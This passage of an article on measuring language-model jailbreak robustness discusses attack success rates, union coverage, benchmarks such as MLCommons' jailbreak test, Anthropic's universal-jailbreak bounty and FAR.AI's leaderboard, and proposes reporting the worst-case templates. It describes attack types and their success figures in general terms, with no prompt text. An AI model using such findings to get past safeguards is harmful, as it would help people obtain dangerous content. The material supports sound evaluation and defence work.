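A second attack, in which one AI model rewords prompts for another, was less sensitive to its settings. Over nine combinations of settings, the best ASR was 69% on Mistral-7B and 75% on Qwen3-0.6B, and the means were 39.7% and 51.6%. The variant sensitivities were therefore 0.43 and 0.31. Trying all three versions of the attacker's instructions, with three rounds of rewording each, raised coverage to 88% and 93%.

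Both measures depend on what the testers chose to try. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 cipher settings never worked. Leaving them out would raise the mean to 8.1% and lower the variant sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.52, although the attack would be equally dangerous.

Extra attempts can raise union coverage, even though settings that never succeed don't affect it. Each request received 36 attempts, one per setting. If each setting had succeeded at its measured rate, independently of the other settings and of the request, union coverage would have been about 65% on Llama-3.1-8B and 96% on Qwen3-0.6B. The real figures were lower, so the settings tended to succeed on the same requests. Part of the gain over the best setting may come from making 36 attempts instead of one. Running the best setting 36 times on each request would have shown how much.

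The three target models are also old and small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters each. Maple and colleagues left out leading commercial models because testing so many settings on them would have cost too much. The gap they found between the best result and the mean may therefore be different on the models most people use.

Readers can already calculate the mean from a paper that compares several settings, provided it gives every setting's ASR. To calculate union coverage, they also need to know which requests each setting worked on, and papers rarely publish that. Authors who have already run the settings could report union coverage with little extra work.

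### Success rates that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it is often meaningless to rank attacks by the best success rates reported in different papers. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each study measured its quantity accurately.

Their main example is a paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, both on Llama 2 13B. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The older method got one response per request. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better.

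Repeated attempts may explain much of the success that researchers attribute to clever prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and submitted each one unaltered 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with the model set to give highly varied responses. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best method in the earlier comparison had scored 88% with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

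Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed up to 25 responses, while a fictional-story template succeeded on 32% with one response. With a limit of five responses each, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the story template rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, which may explain part of the reversal.

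ASR also depends on the choice of requests. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak. Ten of the requests concerned political activities, a category in which the earlier comparison had reported especially high success. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that OpenAI's policy clearly forbade answering one of the ten and clearly allowed answering two. They judged the other seven borderline. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence of how well a model resists dangerous ones.

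Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can make different kinds of mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge mostly misses successes on one model and mostly raises false alarms on the other, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. Other researchers had found that their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

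Comparisons within one study avoid many of these problems, especially if the study publishes detailed results. Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR for every combination of eight attacks, three models and three judges. According to their scoring model, the eight attacks averaged 10% on Llama 2 and 23% on Qwen3-8B, while the best attack reached 30% and 50%. The overall mean doesn't show these worst cases, but readers can find them in the full table.

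The best attack also depends on the judge. An attack that rewords requests persuasively ranked first under the scoring model, with 52.7% across the three models, but scored only 6.7% under the trained classifier. The story template scored 37.3% under the scoring model and 0% under the classifier. A paper that reported only its best attack under one judge would not show this disagreement.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

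The most ambitious attempt at a common standard comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. In October 2025 it published a draft, version 0.5, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe. They sent 1,200 requests in twelve categories of harm to 39 models with downloadable weights, first without a jailbreak and then in versions altered by each of a set of attack tactics. The headline statistic is the resilience gap:

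resilience gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack

Over all the models, the share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

This plain average counts every tactic equally, which hides the models' worst results. The two strongest tactics had a large effect on the models' scores, while the weakest had almost none. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that including weak tactics dampens the effect of strong ones. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's share of safe responses by more than 30 points.

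The averages also combine models that respond very differently to the same attack. In a smaller trial with five models that accept images, one tactic produced an unsafe response every time on one model and never on another, so its average over the five would not match either model's result.

Readers can't identify the worst cases because MLCommons withheld the names of the models and the tactics. Its policy is to keep results anonymous while a benchmark is in development, and publishing the tactics could help attackers. It described the attacks privately to the owners of the systems it tested.

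MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, shows only a grade for each anonymous model. The top grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe responses, and the other grades depend on how a model compares with a reference model. A model is graded "Good" if between 7.7% and 23.1% of its responses are unsafe, and "Fair" if more are, up to 46.3%. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade than without attacks, and none did better than "Good". Two models with the same grade could differ by a factor of two or three in how often they gave unsafe responses, and the grades don't show whether one tactic caused most of those responses.

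Judge errors may also have inflated the resilience gap. In a check on 921 items altered with the attack tactics, the judge wrongly marked 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones. A judge with those error rates would mark at least 29.7% of responses as unsafe on any test, but this one marked only 20.1% when there was no attack. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower on ordinary requests than in the check. If the error rates from the check held for the whole attack test, the true share of unsafe responses under attack would be about 19%, not the reported 40%. Goel and colleagues consider the judge steady enough for comparing models in a draft benchmark, but not accurate enough for a finished one.

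They also warn against reading the grades as a measure of risk. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so they note that any number of unsafe responses above zero could be considered almost equally risky. The benchmark is meant to encourage developers to defend against known kinds of jailbreak.

Version 0.7, from February 2026, classifies jailbreaks by how they influence a model and assigns each prompt to exactly one category, according to MLCommons (2026). It contained no new scores. In the accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that famous jailbreak styles dominate existing test sets, leaving less visible ones underrepresented. They want testers to sample evenly across the categories and report results for each kind of attack.

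Sampling attacks evenly makes a test more likely to uncover an unfamiliar weakness, but it doesn't bring the average closer to the success rate of real attacks. If most attackers copy famous jailbreaks, a test set dominated by those jailbreaks may predict real attacks better than a balanced one. Version 0.5 had recommended choosing tactics that represent how people attack models in practice. Separate results for each attack can both reveal unfamiliar weaknesses and help predict real attacks, which a single average can't do.

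Separate results also help expose judging errors. When MLCommons tried attacks from across its classification, it found that a judge's overall accuracy could hide consistent failures on particular kinds of attack. If a judge misses most successes of the strongest attack, that attack will look weak, and even a detailed table will not show the model's worst results.

Version 1.0, the current version, breaks down results by attack, so readers can find the most successful attack in the test, which they couldn't do with the draft. They still can't tell how many people use it.

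### Leaderboards with one number per model

Gray Swan's public ranking for chemical and biological weapons condenses jailbreak tests even further, ordering 54 models by the chance that one jailbreak attempt will succeed. The company keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether a few attacks account for most of the successes. It draws its attacks from its own public competitions, so the average probably doesn't represent what novices paste into a chatbot.

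Gray Swan's figure covers both single-message jailbreaks and attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco, the networking company, measured the two separately on 15 models and found that a model's result on one poorly predicted its result on the other.

| Model | ASR with one message | ASR over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

The difference exceeded 15 percentage points for eight of the models, and it went in both directions. Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 points less vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages than to single-message attacks. Both models in the table now have successors, but the results show how much an average over the two kinds of attack can hide. Cisco also notes that several widely used benchmarks, including the MLCommons one, test only single messages, so a template that needs several messages to work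 wouldn't appear in their results.

A newer ranking, the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common adversarial techniques. Measuring this balance discourages developers from making a model look safe by having it refuse too much. But a model's overall score could improve because it answers more harmless requests, even if the same jailbreaks still work on it. To judge jailbreak resistance, readers would need the adversarial test's results for each technique.

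FAR.AI's leaderboard is an exception, since it ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak instead of by an average.

### What developers and governments publish

The refusal rate OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra is an average over its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, so it doesn't show how well the best jailbreaks worked. The times Davies gave for the UK AI Security Institute's testers are closer to the worst case, because they measure how long experts took to find an attack that works broadly. A developer can't improve this result by adding weak attacks to the test. But the time depends on who is testing and what they already know, and it doesn't show how many other universal jailbreaks exist.

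### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic goes further by paying outsiders to look for the worst failures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four versions of the filters that Anthropic places around its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received eight forbidden questions and tried to find one jailbreaking strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them.

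To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question, then used language models to turn those answers into a list of key points. A participant's answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well on this list as the model without safeguards did. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

Payments rose with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round. For the two later systems, Anthropic paid more for universal strategies and less for narrow ones, and added a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail. Participants therefore had good reason to keep improving one strategy instead of submitting many that each worked on a single question.

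| Filter system | Attempts | Strategies answering at least six questions | Strategies answering all eight | High-risk finds per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 |

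An average attack success rate (ASR) would have made all four systems look almost perfect. Even the oldest had only 13 high-risk finds in 695,000 attempts, but four of the strategies that produced those finds worked on every question. Anyone who obtained one of them could have expected detailed answers to most similar questions.

Cunningham and colleagues used an average to compare filter designs quickly. They ran the designs on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, and the best version of a filter that reads the model's internal activity let through about 1.4% of the attacks. An average suits a comparison on a fixed set of attacks. They relied instead on new attempts by people to support their claims about how well the finished systems resist universal jailbreaks.

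The last column of the table is also a kind of average, the number of jailbreaks found divided by the number of attempts. Anthropic uses it because some systems received far more testing than others. But the rate would fall if participants sent more hopeless attempts, even if they found the same number of jailbreaks. Anthropic reduces this problem by excluding participants if its filters blocked 5% or less of their messages, since those participants may have been using their free access for something else.

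The rates are also uncertain because participants found so few high-risk strategies. If the production system had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, participants would have found 3.7 of them on average in 198,000 attempts. They would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming each discovery was independent. The improvement is probably real, but this comparison alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the payments before testing the last two systems, and the systems protected different Claude models.

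Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system, since no strategy answered all eight questions. The strategy that answered at least six would count as universal under Anthropic's usual definition, which requires only a majority.

Requiring answers to all eight questions can exclude very dangerous strategies. A strategy with a 90% chance of working on each question in a domain has only a 43% chance of working on all eight, with a single try at each, but a 96% chance of working on at least six. A strategy with a 60% chance on each question would work on at least six about 32% of the time. Eight questions are enough to identify the strongest strategies, but too few to estimate precisely the share of a domain's questions each one works on. The number of questions each strategy worked on is therefore more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

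The bounty can also miss jailbreaks that other testers find. No participant found a jailbreak that got the third system in the table to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A count of zero means only that one group of people, working for a given reward, didn't find a universal jailbreak in the time they spent.

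## How to report the weakest tail

A one-page report can show how well a model resists jailbreaks both on average and against the most effective templates. Maple and colleagues already ask researchers who publish an attack to report the attack success rate (ASR) of every setting they tried, as well as the best, the mean and the union coverage. Someone who tests a model against a collection of templates also needs to report where the templates came from, how popular they are and how easily an attacker could get the most effective one.

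### An invented evaluation

Suppose testers find 800 templates on public websites and forums, counting near-copies as one. They draw 200 at random, put each of 100 harmful requests into each template, and send every combination to the model once, a total of 20,000 attempts. The company that runs the model tells them how often people used each of the 200 templates.

| Template's rank by ASR | Requests each one got answered | Share of attempts with these 200 templates |
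|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 12% |
| 2 | 80 | 2% |
| 3 | 76 | 1% |
| 4 to 10 | 40 | 10% in total |
| 11 to 40 | 10 | 35% in total |
| 41 to 200 | 1 | 40% in total |

The testers' report could look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pool and sampling | 200 templates drawn at random from 800 public ones |
| Attempts and judge | One attempt per template and request; automated judge that recognises 85% of successes and wrongly passes 0.2% of failures |
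| Average ASR | 4.9% |
| Best-template ASR | 77%, chosen and scored on different requests |
| Average ASR of the worst 5% of templates | 52% |
| Templates with an ASR of at least 75% | 1.5% (95% interval: 0.5% to 4.3%) |
| Testing cost per template above that threshold | $133 |
| Union coverage of the best 1, 3 and 10 templates | 84%, 94%, 97% |
| ASR after ten attempts | 90% with template 1, 3% with no template |
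| Popularity-weighted ASR | 20.3% by attempts, 12.2% by accounts (company logs, covering 30% of all jailbreak attempts) |
| Ten most severe requests | Template 1 got 1 answered, template 2 got 7 |
| Best template's age and availability | Public for seven months, usable without changes |

The average ASR is (84 + 80 + 76 + 7 × 40 + 30 × 10 + 160 × 1) / 20,000 = 980 / 20,000 = 4.9%, but three templates each work on more than three quarters of the requests.

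### What the percentages describe

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR is an estimate, and that researchers should first define what it estimates. They ask researchers to specify exactly what counts as success, the range of requests the test is meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. Researchers who test many templates also need to define the pool of templates, because a percentage of an undefined pool is meaningless.

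For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues drew about equally from the 23 techniques in their pool that can carry a request on their own, and chose the additions at random. Their percentages therefore describe templates drawn that way. If they had given more weight to the techniques people use most, they might have found a different share of universal jailbreaks on the same models.

The judge's error rates let readers correct the results. The usual formula for judge error can be turned round to give the true rate:

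true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the invented evaluation, TPR is 85% and FPR is 0.2%, so the correction raises the average ASR from 4.9% to 5.5% and the best template's from 77% to 91%. The judge's missed successes hardly affect the average but make the best template look much less reliable than it is. The correction assumes the judge is equally accurate on every template, which may be wrong, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring its errors separately for each model and each jailbreak method.

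### Why the best score is too high

Template 1 got answers to 84 of the 100 requests, but the report gives 77% for the best template, because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of the same problem in ordinary prompt writing, where researchers try several prompts on the same labelled data and report the highest score.

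The remedy is to choose the best template on half of the requests and score it on the other half. Suppose the invented results divide like this:

| Template | First 50 requests | Other 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 (90%) | 39 (78%) |
| 2 | 38 (76%) | 42 (84%) |
| 3 | 38 (76%) | 38 (76%) |

Template 1 scores highest on the first half and then scores 78% on the second. Choosing on the second half instead selects template 2, which scores 84% there and then 76% on the first. The average of 78% and 76% is 77%. Testers should split the requests at random but keep near-identical ones in the same half. Otherwise, a template that did well by chance on one wording would do well again on the other.

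In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on public leaderboards that rank AI models by ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. Luck had inflated this score by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 improvements in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Over 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

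Splitting the requests leaves only half of them for scoring. The 95% interval for 39 successes out of 50 runs from 65% to 87%. Xu and colleagues use a method that keeps all the data:

1. Draw a random sample of the tasks, smaller than the full set, allowing repeats. For 500 tasks, they draw 268.
2. Rank the models on this sample, and note by how much the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full set.
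3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), where m is the size of the sample and N is the number of tasks, because scores from a smaller sample are noisier.

The result is an estimate of how much luck inflated the top score. To check it, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The same method would work for templates, with templates in place of models and requests in place of tasks. It assumes that the tasks are independent random draws, which requests written category by category are not. However, the corrections for SWE-bench changed little when Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption.

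The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so four times as many requests would halve it. It is greatest when many templates are almost equally good. If one template is much better than the others, luck has little influence on which one scores highest, and splitting the requests will hardly change the result.

### Averaging the worst few percent

Even with fair scoring, the best template's ASR depends on a single template that testers might have missed if they had drawn a different 200. A steadier measure is the average ASR of the worst 5% of templates, meaning those that work best against the model. In the invented evaluation these are the top ten, with an average of (84 + 80 + 76 + 7 × 40) / 10 = 52%. The next template works on only 10% of requests, so ranking the templates on either half of the requests would almost certainly give the same top ten, though luck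 decides which comes first.

This kind of average is formally called conditional value at risk. If L is an item's harm score and v is the score that only the worst 5% of items reach or exceed, the measure is the mean of L among items with L ≥ v. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied it to eleven models and 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and a formula combined the scores into one measure of risk.

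Ranking the eleven models by average risk gives almost the same order as ranking them by risk on their worst 5% of prompts. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places. Gemini had a slightly higher average risk, 0.463 against 0.449, but a lower risk on its worst 5%, 3.50 against 3.78. In Abhishek and colleagues' main table, wherever one model's worst 5% is twice as bad as another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as high. The table therefore contains no example of the pattern they emphasise, in which models with similar averages differ more than twofold in their worst 5%. Jailbreak results may behave differently, because a few templates can work nearly every time while most never work.

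Adding templates that never work can lower the average for the worst 5%, but it doesn't change the best-template ASR. If the testers added 200 such templates, the worst 5% would consist of 20 templates instead of ten, and its average would fall from 52% to 31%. Reporting the average of the ten most successful templates, whatever the size of the pool, avoids this problem.

### If the worst case is always bad

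Reporting only the best-template ASR could make every model look bad, because determined testers can nearly always find something that works. Two models might each have a template that works on 80% of requests, but on one of them it might be the only such template in thousands. The share of templates above a threshold and the effort needed to find one distinguish these models.

Three of the 200 invented templates reach the threshold of 75%, or 1.5%. Because the testers drew the 200 at random, this also estimates the share in the full pool, about 12 of the 800. Timm and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of such shares with the Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n templates, its two ends are:

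[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 out of 200, the interval is 0.5% to 4.3%, or roughly 4 to 35 templates in the pool. Of FAR.AI's 1,000 random templates, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5, which gives an interval of 5.0% to 8.0%, and 18 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives 1.1% to 2.8%. These two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

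The cost line is the price of the test divided by the number of templates above the threshold. If each attempt costs 2 cents, 20,000 attempts cost $400, or $133 for each of the three templates. An attacker who tried the 200 templates in random order would reach the first of those three after about 50 templates on average. Someone who already knew where to find template 1 would pay nothing, so the report needs the availability line as well as the cost line.

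### What a count of zero shows

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among its 1,000 random templates on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of the pool were universal, the chance of drawing none in n attempts would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 1,000 templates, the limit is 0.3%. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, that could still be about 300,000 universal templates. The limit applies only to templates drawn from that pool in the same way, so it doesn't cover adaptive attacks or techniques missing from the pool.

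Kaur shows how to calculate the strength of the evidence from a zero. To compare the possibility that the share of universal templates is p with the possibility that it is half of p, multiply the odds in favour of the higher share by [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n, where n is the number of templates tested. With 1,000 templates and a p of 1%, the factor is 0.0065, so the zero nearly rules out the higher share. With a p of 0.1%, the factor is 0.61, and the zero barely helps to decide between the two. A zero from the same number of tests is weaker evidence when the danger is rarer, and for sufficiently rare dangers no practical number of random tests would be enough.

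A failed attack by experts can be much stronger evidence than a harmless answer to a fixed prompt. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. About 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed set of prompts would provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the same experts would also succeed against 90% of strong systems, their failure would not change those odds. A report should therefore list expert attacks separately from random ones, with the time the experts spent and their results on other models.

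When the question is about templates, the limit should be based on the number of templates, not the number of attempts. The invented evaluation has 20,000 attempts but only 200 templates. If none of the templates had reached the threshold, the upper limit for the pool would have been about 1.5%, however many requests the testers had tried with each.

### Coverage and the number of attempts

The union coverage of the β best templates is the share of requests that at least one of them gets answered. It corresponds to the top-β success rate for passwords. Template 1 gets answers to 84 of the 100 requests. Template 2 works on 9 of the other 16, and template 3 adds one more, so the best three cover 94. The next seven add another three, so the best ten cover 97.

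Template 3 works on 76 requests alone but adds only one, because at least one of the first two templates already works on the other 75. A template further down the ranking might add more. Maple and colleagues order their settings so that each one adds as many new requests as possible, which shows how few settings an attacker would need if they knew in advance which requests each one works on. Ranking by ASR doesn't require that knowledge, so it is closer to what an ordinary attacker could do.

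Part of the gain from ten templates may come from making ten attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing an attack with the unaltered request over the same number of attempts. In the invented evaluation, ten attempts with no template get answers to 3 requests, ten attempts with template 1 get answers to 90, and one attempt with each of the ten best templates gets answers to 97. Using different templates therefore accounts for 7 of the 97. Angell and colleagues want evaluations to cover rare answers to a prompt as well as unusual prompts, and reporting results for both one and ten attempts partly does this too.

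The judge's false alarms add up here as well. If the model always refuses a request, the chance of at least one false success is 2% over the ten best templates but 33% over all 200, so coverage of the whole pool would mean little. Coverage of the ten best templates can be checked by hand, since people need to confirm only one success for each of the 97 requests.

### Popularity without the prompts

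With shares of attempts as weights, the popularity-weighted ASR is:

0.12 × 84 + 0.02 × 80 + 0.01 × 76 + 0.10 × 40 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.40 × 1 = 20.3%

Suppose the six groups of templates have 4%, 1%, 1%, 8%, 36% and 50% of the accounts. The ASR weighted by accounts is then 12.2%. This is more than four times the average ASR, and half of it comes from template 1.

Testers also have to report what share of real use the weights cover. In the example, the 200 templates account for 30% of the jailbreak attempts on the service, and nobody has measured how often the other 70% succeed. The overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 × 20.3% = 6.1%, if all the others fail, to 76.1%, if they all succeed. The width of this range always equals the untested share of attempts. A random draw of 200 templates from 800 has a 75% chance of missing the most popular one, so testers should also test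 the most popular templates. They should report these separately so that the average and the threshold share still describe a random sample.

Testers often have no popularity data. They should then leave the line blank, because filling it with the average would treat all templates as equally popular. They can still show how much popularity matters. If the other 199 templates, which have an average ASR of 4.5%, are equally popular, each 10-point increase in template 1's popularity raises the overall success rate by about 8 points.

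Companies have reason to keep such data private because their logs contain what people typed. Yahoo! had a similar worry about passwords, so it let Bonneau publish statistics such as min-entropy but not the full list of counts, even though the list contained no passwords. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *My Yahoo! password histograms are now available (with differential privacy!)*, Bonneau had always hoped to share the list, but Yahoo! wouldn't agree without a formal model of privacy.

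*Differentially Private Password Frequency Lists* (Blocki, Datta and Bonneau, 2016) uses a small example to show how counts alone can reveal a user's password. Of ten users, eight have one password and two have another, and the service publishes only the counts 8 and 2. An attacker who has learned nine of the users' passwords from a leak elsewhere can work out the tenth.

Their solution was to change the counts slightly at random, using a standard called differential privacy. If f and f′ are the lists of counts with and without one person, and S is any set of possible published lists, then the random procedure M must satisfy:

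Pr[M(f) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(f′) in S] + δ

With a small ε and a negligible δ, the published list would have been almost as likely if that person had never had an account, so an attacker can learn almost nothing about the person's password from it. This protection reduced accuracy only slightly. In tests on the RockYou list, the strictest setting distorted the counts by 0.19% of the number of users, which limits the error in any top-β success rate to 0.38 percentage points. Looser settings had far smaller errors. Yahoo! agreed to a release on these terms. *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus* (Bonneau, 2015) contains 51 files of counts, which total 131 kilobytes when compressed.

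An AI company could publish counts for jailbreak templates in the same way, with two changes. First, it would have to publish each template's ASR with its count, or calculate the popularity-weighted ASR itself. Counts alone would show how concentrated jailbreaking is, but readers couldn't calculate the weighted ASR without knowing which success rate belonged to which count. Second, the company should count accounts rather than attempts, or limit how many attempts each account can add, because a single account can run a template thousands of times and the privacy guarantee weakens as one person's share of the data grows.

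### Publishing the number and withholding the text

Readers need to know how well the worst template works, but they don't need its text, which could help attackers. Timm and colleagues left the operational details of successful jailbreaks out of their public report. They sent the full version to the leading AI companies before publication, and they offer it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

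Testers can also publish the full grid of results without any text. For the invented evaluation, the grid would have 200 rows and 100 columns, with a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure. Anyone could then recalculate the average, the threshold share or the union coverage, or try a different threshold. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier researchers' data were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to keep every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and repeated attempts, so that others can check how each success came about.

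The report should label templates with arbitrary codes. A plain hash of the text would be unsafe for a public template, because an attacker could hash every prompt on the same websites and look for a match. Adding a long secret number before hashing, as in the Yahoo! study, prevents this.

A report can give a template's age and availability just as discreetly. From "public for seven months", readers can tell that a novice could have copied the template and that the developer has had time to respond, but they don't learn where to find it. For a template that experts wrote themselves, the report would instead give the number of hours they needed.

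Even when testers withhold the text, attackers can learn from a published figure of 77% which model is worth trying, especially if a rival model scores near zero. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the developer time to fix the weakness before publishing, but a developer that does nothing shouldn't be able to delay the report indefinitely.

### Adding severity

All of these figures count an answer about shoplifting the same as an answer about nerve gas. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose weighting answers by what could follow from them:

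expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the act, given the answer

A language model rated severity and the difficulty of carrying out the act, each from 1 to 5. The difficulty rating reflects the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved, and people checked it. The probability falls as difficulty rises.

Researchers rated harmful prompts from two public chat logs by how difficult the requested acts are to carry out, and most were for easy acts. The average difficulty rating was 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat-4.8M. Ratings for four widely used sets of test requests were about 1.5 times as high on average. The open model they examined also answered requests for easy acts more often than requests for difficult ones. A test made up mostly of difficult acts could therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

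The formula's weakness is its scale. A severity score of 5 counts only five times as much as a score of 1, although a mass poisoning is far more than five times as bad as a petty theft. If likelihood also had a score from 1 to 5, a catastrophe that hardly anyone could cause and a trivial offence that anyone could commit would both score 5. Chen and colleagues' ratings are useful for grouping requests, but their product has no clear meaning.

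Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately from success, because readers may not be able to tell from a combined figure how much each contributes. Suppose that 60 of the 100 invented requests are moderately harmful, 30 are seriously harmful and 10 could help someone kill many people.

| | Moderate (60) | Serious (30) | Most severe (10) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 58 | 25 | 1 | 84 |
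| Template 2 | 48 | 25 | 7 | 80 |

Template 1 has the higher ASR, but template 2 is far more dangerous. If a serious request counts ten times as much as a moderate one, and a most severe request a hundred times as much, the severity-weighted ASR is 30% for template 1 and 73% for template 2. With weights of 1, 3 and 5, the figures are 69% and 79%. Because the gap depends so much on the weights, the report should give the count for each of the three severity levels and let readers apply their own weights.

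Ten requests are too few for a precise estimate. Template 2 succeeded on seven, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 40% to 89%. Testers who care most about catastrophic misuse should include a larger share of such requests than real users send, then apply popularity weights if they also want to describe ordinary use.
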